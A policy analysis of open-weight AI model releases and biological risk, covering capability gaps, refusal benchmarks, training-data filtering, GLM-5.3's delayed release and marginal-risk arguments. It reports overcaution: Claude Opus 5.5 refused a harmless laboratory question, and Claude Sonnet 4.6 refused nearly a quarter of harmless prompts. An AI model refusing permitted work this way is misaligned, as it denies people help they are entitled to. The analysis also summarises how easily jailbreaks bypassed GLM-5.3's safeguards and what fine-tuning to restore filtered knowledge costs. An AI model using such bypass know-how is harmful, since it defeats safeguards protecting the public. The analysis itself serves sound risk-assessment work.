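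Wallace and colleagues write that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They say safe releases will then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards certain tasks. They also call for better defences outside the model, including against biological threats. Casper and colleagues find still little research on safety tools made for open weights.

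## What do other developers do as open models near the biological thresholds?

Developers' responses vary, and the clearest example so far involved hacking. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The leading open models are probably about as capable in biology as the first closed model that OpenAI treated as High, but none of the evaluations described below places one at or above a biological threshold. Most of these evaluations test hacking or refusals and don't measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

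### How far open models trail closed ones

OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the company's flagship at the time; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. If even a company's cheapest new model gets this rating, cost is unlikely to keep the same ability out of open models for long.

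OpenAI sells access to these models because it believes its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Classifiers monitor the internal activity of Sol and Terra while the models generate text, and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Other systems scan conversations, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks. A developer that released the weights of an equally capable model would have to rely on whatever safeguards it had built into them.

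Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general ability. The real gap is probably longer, according to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, because an open model needs to beat the older closed model in only 5% of statistical resamples for Epoch to count it as caught up, and because companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026) puts the gap at about three months.

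The lag seems longer in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3.

None of these figures is for biology, so they support only a rough inference. If GLM-5.3 were also seven months behind in biology, it would match the closed models of January 2026, which came half a year after ChatGPT agent, the first model OpenAI treated as High. GLM-5.3 would have to lag by about 13 months to fall short of ChatGPT agent.

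A lag that long is possible. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, three leading Chinese models scored a little over half as well as o3 at finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols, although OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned them or let them search the web. Open models may have caught up faster on ordinary benchmarks than on this kind of practical help, which matters most to a novice.

The gap between open and closed models is also getting harder to measure. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores, with no clear improvement over earlier models. Closed models may have levelled off, giving open ones a chance to catch up, or the tests may have become too easy to show progress. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, supports the second explanation. It found that many benchmark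 tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real dangers. Two models with similar average scores could therefore differ a lot on those difficult tasks.

### Few direct tests of biology

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) compares recent open and closed models on a harmless laboratory question. Constantinides and Quick asked the models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells so that a laboratory can read the DNA of microbes in a patient's sample. The models could search for and read papers. Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, graded their reports.

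Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 85% at their highest settings, and DeepSeek's report cost five cents. GLM-5.3 scored 75%, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds.

One question isn't enough to rank these models, and DeepSeek's score fell to 60% at a lower setting. But it is the sort of question a working scientist asks. It concerns a counterintuitive mechanism on which little has been published, and the open models explained that mechanism well. Their mistakes were in judging conflicting studies, and Claude Opus 5 made similar mistakes.

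Governments have published more about open models' hacking abilities than about their biological capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched on 16 July and planned to release as open weights by 27 July, but their published assessment covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3's hacking ability in September. Officials may have tested biological capabilities privately, but outsiders have no similar government assessment to compare with a biological threshold. The White House's voluntary testing framework wouldn't have filled this gap, because it exempted open models and focused on hacking.

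### The same ability can get different ratings

Whether an open model is near a biological threshold also depends on which developer's threshold is used. In July 2026, the month OpenAI rated all of GPT-5.6 High, Google DeepMind said that none of its models had reached its critical level. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* reports that Helen King, the company's vice president of responsibility, based this on evaluations Google runs throughout development. She told Axios that if a model were reaching that level and Google lacked appropriate mitigations, "we would not be launching".

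*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold that Google sets below its critical level, and that Google added precautionary safeguards. According to the paper, Anthropic applies protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but places it below a higher threshold for helping experts make new ones.

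Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions and some from OpenAI's caution in applying the High rating. An open model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro might therefore be High by OpenAI's standard but below the critical level by Google's.

The best evidence on novices, a randomised trial described by Marshall and colleagues, is also inconclusive. Novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from models available in mid-2025. The models made no statistically significant difference overall, though there were signs that they helped with some individual steps. Many people in both groups failed to finish the whole workflow, so the trial might have missed a real effect. The models were from about the same time as ChatGPT agent, so an open model could match that product without enabling a novice to make a weapon.

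King's statement doesn't cover what Google would do with weights. Google publishes the open Gemma models, and the safeguards appropriate for a hosted Gemini model mostly wouldn't work for them. For biology research, Google is instead giving more access to vetted scientists, governments and biosecurity groups. Under its safety framework, this counts as a low-risk restricted release. A vaccine researcher can use a capable model without Google publishing it, but still depends on Google for access.

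### How often open models refuse

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark gives the widest comparison of how developers handle dangerous biology questions. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Models should refuse to answer 249 of them for any user, because they concern the most dangerous topics. Another 149 cover research that could be misused, and SecureBio thinks models should answer these only for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some touch on sensitive subjects, and models should answer them.

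Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models, with no tools and no attempt to trick them. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each answer contained what the user had asked for. The table shows how often some of the open models refused the 398 prompts in the first two groups.

| Model | Developer | Hazardous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 47.1% |
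| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 37.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.AI | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Alibaba | 30–33% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | under 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | under 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | under 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 5.6% |

Three models from Mistral, which publishes the weights of some of its models, refused between 9% and 10% of the harmful questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate, 96.4%, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98% of them.

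Closed models owe some of their advantage to software outside the weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 46% to 74% within weeks. None of its refusals in the first test came from a block in Google's service, but almost all of those in the second did, so the improvement wouldn't have come with the weights if Google had published them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that the refusal rate of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% in October, also because of changes to such blocks.

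One permissive model can also undo much of the benefit of more careful developers' safeguards. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding the answers of five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strong safeguards on closed models therefore offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

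That conclusion is partly right. Someone who wants an answer can clearly get one, but the graders checked only whether the model gave the requested information, not whether it was correct or good enough to act on. An older model that answers everything may give bad advice. A closed model's safeguards still matter for whatever it can do that open models can't yet match.

BioTIER scores are weak evidence about knowledge removal for the same reason. A model trained on filtered data might try to answer a question, get it wrong, and lose marks for not refusing. The scores for gpt-oss therefore don't show whether OpenAI's filter worked, and DeepSeek's low scores don't show that the company left hazardous material in its training data. Refusals are also among the easiest safeguards to remove from an open model, so even a model that scored 100% would have limited protection after release.

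### What developers mean by filtering

Nearly every developer filters its training data, but most kinds of filtering have little to do with weapons. Quality filters remove spam, duplicates and badly written pages. They may raise the proportion of hazardous biology, because scientific papers are well written. EleutherAI's keyword search flagged a slightly larger share of the higher-quality text used at the end of pretraining than of the main pretraining data.

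Toxicity filters screen for abuse, sexual material and similar content. A paper on how a virus spreads contains none of this, so it would pass. Developers may also curate data to make a model harder to jailbreak, but this affects how the model responds to requests more than which facts it learns. Only a filter for biological and chemical hazards is designed to keep a model from learning about them. A model card that mentions "harmful content" may not specify which kind of filtering the developer used.

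It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI filtered biological material from GPT-5.6's training data. OpenAI's description of the data mentions filters for personal information and for harmful or sensitive content, giving sexual material involving minors as the example, but it doesn't mention biology. The company may have used the same weapons filters as for gpt-oss without repeating the detail, or it may have decided that safeguards on its servers were enough.

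The table compares three developers of open language models.

| Developer and model | Filtering for hazardous biology | Was the effect measured? | Was tampering tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, *Deep Ignorance* models | Yes | Yes, against unfiltered models | Yes, including retraining on hazard-related papers |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes, but without the removed documents |
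| Z.AI, GLM-5.3 | Recommended in its framework, but no account of doing it for this model | No published result in the framework | Recommended in its framework, with no result for this model |

The table leaves out Google's Gemma, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the non-profit Ai2. Any of them may still filter hazardous biology or test for tampering.

SecureBio's benchmark could help developers decide what to remove. Marshall and colleagues recommend excluding the most dangerous group of topics, which they describe as a tiny proportion of biomedical knowledge, from training data and also having models refuse questions about them. If a classifier could reliably find the right documents, a filter that narrow would keep the hepatitis papers that EleutherAI's word search discarded.

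The second group, which verified scientists should be able to ask about, is harder to handle in an open model because a company can't check who downloads it. Marshall and colleagues' three-way division therefore works best for hosted models, and a developer planning an open release has to choose one cutoff for all users.

### Why Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights to strengthen the model's safeguards first. It missed the release date it had given and published the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company explained in its model card that hacking abilities had developed faster than expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor.

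During the delay, vetted security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, and Z.AI then widened access through its hosted service. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese company publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the delay set a public precedent.

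GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. People who run the weights themselves can leave out the screening and monitoring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in this comparison, but the result is consistent with other research on how easily people can get round trained refusals.

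Hardware limits who can run GLM-5.3 at home, and KIberblick puts the minimum at 217 GB. But a user can also pay another company to run an open model. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of computational biology, used five hosting companies to get answers from the earlier GLM 5.2. Each host can decide which safeguards to add, and doesn't have to match those on Z.AI's own service.

A short delay also helps less against biological threats than against hacking. Software companies can fix security flaws within days or weeks of their discovery. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities while Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos Preview. No equivalent measure can protect a population from a new pathogen in two weeks.

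The closest biological parallel may be OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to postpone gpt-oss for more safety testing, but the company didn't rate the model High and released it the next month. Arc and EvolutionaryScale left viral data out of Evo 2 and ESM3-open because of biological risk, then published the weights. In none of these accounts did a developer delay, restrict or close an otherwise open model specifically because its biological abilities were too dangerous. Developers don't have to announce such decisions, so there may be undisclosed cases.

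### What Z.AI now recommends

Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI, published in November 2026, gives filtering much more prominence than OpenAI's or Google's. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences currently available, but warn against relying on it alone, partly because researchers can't yet reliably tell which documents produce which abilities.

This ranking is fair when filtering is compared with refusal training or unlearning. It is less reassuring about whether filtering is strong enough, because researchers reversed its effects with little compute in the experiments on medical text and viral proteins.

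The framework's instructions for estimating the remaining risk don't quite match this advice. Tse and colleagues write there that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies once the weights are public. But filtering also still applies, and elsewhere in the document they rank it above most training methods. A developer who followed the risk section literally would give a filter no credit, even after proving that it was hard to undo.

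The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by hosting the model while it studies whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. Filtering could move a model from yellow to green, but only if the risk remained acceptable after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced group could make the model do with access to its weights, but they don't specify how much lower the warning levels should be for an open model than for a closed one.

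They also suggest basing the scrutiny an open model gets on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing, including an outside audit. One that equals them should get standard tests, and one well below them needs only lighter checks.

That makes sense for measuring how much a release adds to what people can already do, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI hosts its High models behind other safeguards, so attackers can't freely use their abilities. An open model could be well behind GPT-6.2 Astra and still be more capable than ChatGPT agent was when OpenAI decided to treat it as High. The framework's red lines and worst-case tests are meant to catch such a model, but they can do so only if the developer runs the biological tests with the same care however far the model is from the frontier.

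## What would show that removal is enough to justify a release?

Removal would be enough if outside testers with the removed documents and a realistic budget couldn't bring the model up to the capability threshold. It could also be enough if they succeeded, as long as few enough people would do the same to keep the remaining risk acceptable. No developer has published either kind of evidence for a model that would otherwise have crossed a biological or chemical threshold. Because retraining takes so little computing, the case for release depends mostly on how hard the removed data are to get and how much help other models already give.

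### Lower capability or a safeguard

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that risk managers traditionally separate inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level after them. If a developer treats removal as a reduction in capability, it claims that the model's inherent risk is low. If it treats removal as a safeguard, it accepts that the inherent risk is high and claims that the residual risk is low.

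| | Removal as lower capability | Removal as a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | The model stays below the threshold after the strongest realistic tampering, and with retrieval | The remaining risk is acceptable |
| Main evidence | Capability scores of tampered versions | Estimates of who could restore the knowledge, how likely they are to do it and what harm would follow |
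| Role of the cost of tampering | Helps decide which attacks are realistic | Directly affects the estimated risk |
| Role of outside protections, such as screening of DNA orders | None | Can lower the estimated risk |
| What would defeat the claim | One realistic attack that takes the model over the threshold | More attackers, or more capable ones, than the developer assumed |

The capability claim resembles what safety researchers call an inability argument. EleutherAI cites earlier work arguing that a model that withstands many different kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability altogether. But when one attack fails, another might still succeed. Tse and colleagues say tampering tests give an upper bound on what attackers could extract, while EleutherAI says its own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. EleutherAI's description is safer for filtered models, since someone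 with better documents could go further than the testers did.

The developer also has to decide who could realistically tamper with the model. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, but a novice can download a version that someone else has retrained, so the tests should also cover more capable attackers. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups.

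### When the two approaches disagree

In a hypothetical example, a model takes a capability test scored out of 100, with the threshold at 50. It would score 70 without filtering, but with filtering it scores 30, or 40 when it can search the web. After a professional team retrains the filtered model on a good dataset, it scores 60.

The developer can't claim that this model is below the threshold, because a realistic attack takes it to 60. It might still be able to rely on filtering as a safeguard. Let q be the chance that a restored version is in circulation, r₁ the yearly chance that the filtered model makes the difference in a serious attack, and r₂ the same chance once people can download a restored version. Then:

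remaining risk = (1 − q) × r₁ + q × r₂

Suppose r₁ is 1 in 100,000, r₂ is 1 in 1,000, and the developer accepts a risk of at most 1 in 10,000. If q is 5%, the remaining risk is about 6 in 100,000, and the developer can publish. If q is 20%, the risk is about 2 in 10,000, which is twice the limit. The risk exceeds the limit once q passes about 9%.

Time also matters, because the developer can't withdraw the weights. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone publishes a version with the removed knowledge restored, the chance that one exists after five years is about 23%. A release that was acceptable in its first year would then exceed the limit, unless newer models had made this one irrelevant.

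The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a second model reaches only 48 after the same tampering. It passes because it is below the threshold, and neither OpenAI's nor Google's framework would require a full assessment of the remaining risk. But if millions of people download it, a model that scores 48 for everyone could add more risk than one that reaches 60 only after work that few people would do.

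An estimate of the remaining risk would be less precise than it sounds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes using historical frequencies, case studies and expert advice to estimate each step of a harmful scenario without language models, then estimating how much a model changes each step. Serious biological attacks are rare, so there is little historical data to use. Tse and colleagues say that estimates for open-weight models are more uncertain than those for hosted ones, and that developers should account for this when using them. If a developer's honest range for q runs from 2% to 30%, the formula can't establish whether removal is enough to justify a release. Requiring the model to stay below the threshold after tampering is stricter, but outsiders can check it more easily.

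### What it costs to retrain a filtered language model

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's adversarial fine-tuning runs took about 10 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU, or $50 at $5 an hour. They assume that EleutherAI's reported 17 hours on two GPUs covered all four of its runs.

A rough calculation supports them. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. An H200 running at a third of its top speed would finish in about ten hours. Even if each run had taken 17 hours on both GPUs, it would have cost only $170.

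The $50 covers one attempt, which may fail. EleutherAI's filtered models still showed some resistance at the end of the test, so full recovery could take more training or better data. But even twenty attempts with different settings would cost only $1,000.

The estimate also leaves out data and skill. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people can't yet fine-tune a language model, and that the estimate assumes a suitable dataset is readily available. Based on the cost of making WMDP, EleutherAI suggests that a good retraining dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert input. If the data cost $30,000, computing would be less than 1% of the total cost.

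That is the best argument for filtering as a safeguard, but it has two weaknesses. Once someone has assembled the dataset, others can copy it. It is also unclear how much data quality matters, so a messy dataset that took little effort to assemble might be good enough.

The cost for larger models is uncertain. The table extends the $50 estimate under two simple assumptions. In the middle column, a larger model needs the same amount of text to recover. In the last column, the amount of text grows in proportion to the model's size.

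| Parameters | Same amount of text | Text grows with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | $50 | $50 |
| 69 billion | $500 | $5,000 |
| 690 billion | $5,000 | $500,000 |

The experiments don't settle which column is closer, since the protein study and Rathi and Radford's work on language models got different results for how retraining scales. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which would make retraining cheaper than the figures in the table. Even the highest figure is below the millions of dollars that OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend on gpt-oss. Computing costs might deter a hobbyist from restoring the removed knowledge to a very large model, but probably not a well-funded group.

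### What other models already offer

A developer can also argue that attackers would have no reason to restore its model, because they could get the same help more easily somewhere else. This is an argument about marginal risk, and a simple formula captures it:

barrier to misuse = the lower of (cost of restoring the capability here, cost of equal help elsewhere)

Restoring the capability is only as difficult as the easiest method, whether that is retraining the model, giving it the missing documents or downloading a version that someone else has restored. Difficulty here includes the money, time and skill required and the chance of getting caught.

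Suppose restoring the removed knowledge to a filtered model costs $30,000. If a rival's open model gives the same help after $1,000 of work, an attacker needs only $1,000 whether or not the developer publishes the filtered model. Withholding it would then protect nobody and deprive people of its benefits. If the cheapest alternative costs $200,000, publishing lowers the attacker's cost to $30,000. A filter therefore needs only to be harder to undo than the safeguards on equally capable models that people can already get, which isn't difficult where those models rely on refusal training.

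*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) is the best-known statement of this approach. According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), it has six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, examines the risk that exists without open models, examines the defences that exist without them, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Unlike a general warning about open models, the framework requires developers to name a specific threat and a comparison.

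The formula assumes that attackers know about the easiest option and can switch to it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) question both assumptions in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. An attacker may never have heard of the more dangerous model, or may find it harder to run than a famous one. The formula also assumes that two models together are no more useful than either alone, which they consider unlikely. This matters especially for filtered models, because a weaker, unfiltered model could supply facts that a stronger, filtered one then helps the user apply.

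The developer also has to know how dangerous the other model is. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure their own models' capabilities and may see only some of a competitor's safeguards. Overestimating the competitor's capability or underestimating its safeguards would make the developer's own release look safer than it is.

### How each release affects the next

The usual reply, which Mowshowitz made about gpt-oss, is that every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose equivalent help costs an attacker $100,000, and developers consider a release acceptable if it lowers that cost by no more than a fifth. If each release lowers it by the full fifth, the cost falls to $80,000 after the first release, $64,000 after the second and about $11,000 after the tenth, although every developer followed the rule. If they had all used the original $100,000 as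 the baseline, the second release would have failed, because it brought the total reduction to 36%.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls a fixed comparison of this kind a "pre-AI" baseline, which assumes a world without modern AI systems. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. OpenAI uses a pre-AI baseline for its High threshold and a post-AI baseline for its provision on rivals' releases.

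Open weights make the problem worse because they lower the barrier permanently. If a rival later withdraws a dangerous hosted model, attackers will again find it harder to get equal help elsewhere. But if another developer has already used that model to justify an open release, attackers can still use the open model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to judge each open release by comparing it with the previous one.

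Williams and colleagues found that six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. They compare this to an airline asking a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. They also think a company could face lawsuits if it recognised a risk, added safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor was careless.

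*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports measuring the risk that AI adds, but warns that counting competitors' expected models could lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to. It also says companies should state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that accepting the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The arithmetic can be misleading. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would be 99.2%, and it would still be 96% if one of them stopped. Each could truthfully say that it added only about three percentage points.

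The marginal-risk argument is still useful for a single decision, since withholding something attackers already have does little good. But it also needs a fixed baseline and a limit on total risk. Tse and colleagues recommend testing both the worst case and the added risk, and periodically reviewing whether a series of releases has changed what developers should consider acceptable.

### The missing tests

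*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues, describes many of the gaps in the evidence. The table lists what a developer could publish before a release to address these gaps and those in the filtering experiments.

| Evidence | Present state | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering budget | No agreed budget or unit of measurement | Results at several stated levels of money, data and skill |
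| Unfiltered comparison | Researchers have done it for small models | A matched pair of smaller models, and the main model retrained on the removed documents |
| Retrieval | Mostly short questions with the answer supplied | Realistic tasks, comparing people with and without the model |
| Outside replication | Rare before release | Results from testers who choose their own attacks |
| Disclosure | Often a few sentences | What the filter removed, how much, and its error rates |

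Researchers measure tampering in steps, tokens, compute or human effort, so the same attack can look large in one unit and small in another. A common set of tampering budgets would let people compare filters. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, companies may add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they choose. They also say nobody knows whether developers can build enough resistance into a model to create a meaningful barrier.

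Comparing the filtered model with one trained on unfiltered data shows whether the filter had an effect. This comparison matters more if the developer credits the filter with preventing harm than if the developer claims only that the tampered model stays below the threshold, because the second claim doesn't depend on why the model scores low. Retraining the main model on the removed documents tests both claims, as long as the testers have enough data and time.

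Casper and colleagues want researchers to compare models that know a subject with models that don't, when both can search for information. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. A trial could give every participant the relevant documents for a harmless stand-in task, then give one group no model, another the filtered model and a third an unfiltered one. If 10% succeeded with documents alone, 12% with the filtered model and 30% with the unfiltered one, filtering would have removed most of the model's help. If 28% succeeded with the filtered model instead, filtering would have made little difference.

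Outside replication matters because papers on tamper-resistant training often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues report that other researchers' tests have found much less resistance. Filtering needs the same scrutiny. Some developers of open models use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder even good-faith safety testing.

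Disclosure was poor in Casper and colleagues' survey of ten of the most downloaded open model families released in 2025. The developers of six families mentioned curating data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and some of these descriptions covered later training rather than pretraining. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't take unreported work into account.

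Publishing a full list of the removed documents would help anyone trying to restore the knowledge. EleutherAI published its models and filtering code but withheld the documents it had removed. A developer could give its removed documents to a government institute or a vetted evaluator and publish summary figures. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that might one day let a developer prove it excluded certain data without revealing the rest, but these methods need far too much computing power for a large model.

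### Objections to relying on removal

Some objections come from people who want more openness. Biologists lose the filtered knowledge along with everyone else, and a researcher can't easily tell what a model has never learned. A laboratory can add the material back more easily than an attacker can, because it already has data and expertise and can work openly, but a small clinic with no machine-learning staff can't do the same. A filtered release still gives biologists more than they would have had if the developer had kept the model private, though less than if it had published the full model.

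On a hosted service, the developer can avoid much of this loss. EleutherAI suggests connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive material only when a trusted user is using it. The model's ability to use retrieved material, which is a weakness in open models, would then let the developer control who can draw on that material.

People who want more caution worry that if a company announces it has removed dangerous knowledge, hospitals, regulators or its own managers might be falsely reassured and neglect other protections. It would help to replace claims like "the model is safe" with more precise ones that others can check and challenge, such as "the model stayed below the threshold after 300 million tokens of retraining by an outside team." But a press release may leave out the conditions stated in the technical report.

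The objection that published weights can't be recalled is harder to answer, because any estimate of how difficult tampering is can become outdated. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No developer could do that with published weights. Supporters of open models can also cite this episode, because one government's order cut off every customer. The ability to recall a model protects the public only if whoever uses it makes good decisions.

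*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access, with developers opening a model only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Tse and colleagues suggest letting approved users download the weights, so that hospitals and researchers could run a model privately. But a single leak could give unapproved users the weights, and approval favours established institutions. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's server while the rest runs on the user's machine. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, at least in small models.

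Protection outside the model may do more than removing knowledge from it, because it also works against models that people have already downloaded. In August 2026, RAND recommended nine measures, including controlling access to sensitive information, making weapons materials harder to get and detecting signs of misuse (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack is less attractive if a country can contain it. Steph Guerra, the lead author, said that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and argued for several layers of protection that reinforce one another.

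These measures depend on governments, laboratories and suppliers, so a developer can't assume they will be in place by the time it releases the model. Restricting biological data could also slow research. Filtering is cheap, and a developer can do it alone. A developer that bases its release decision on the remaining risk can also count outside protections, but only those that already exist and cover the countries where people will download the model.
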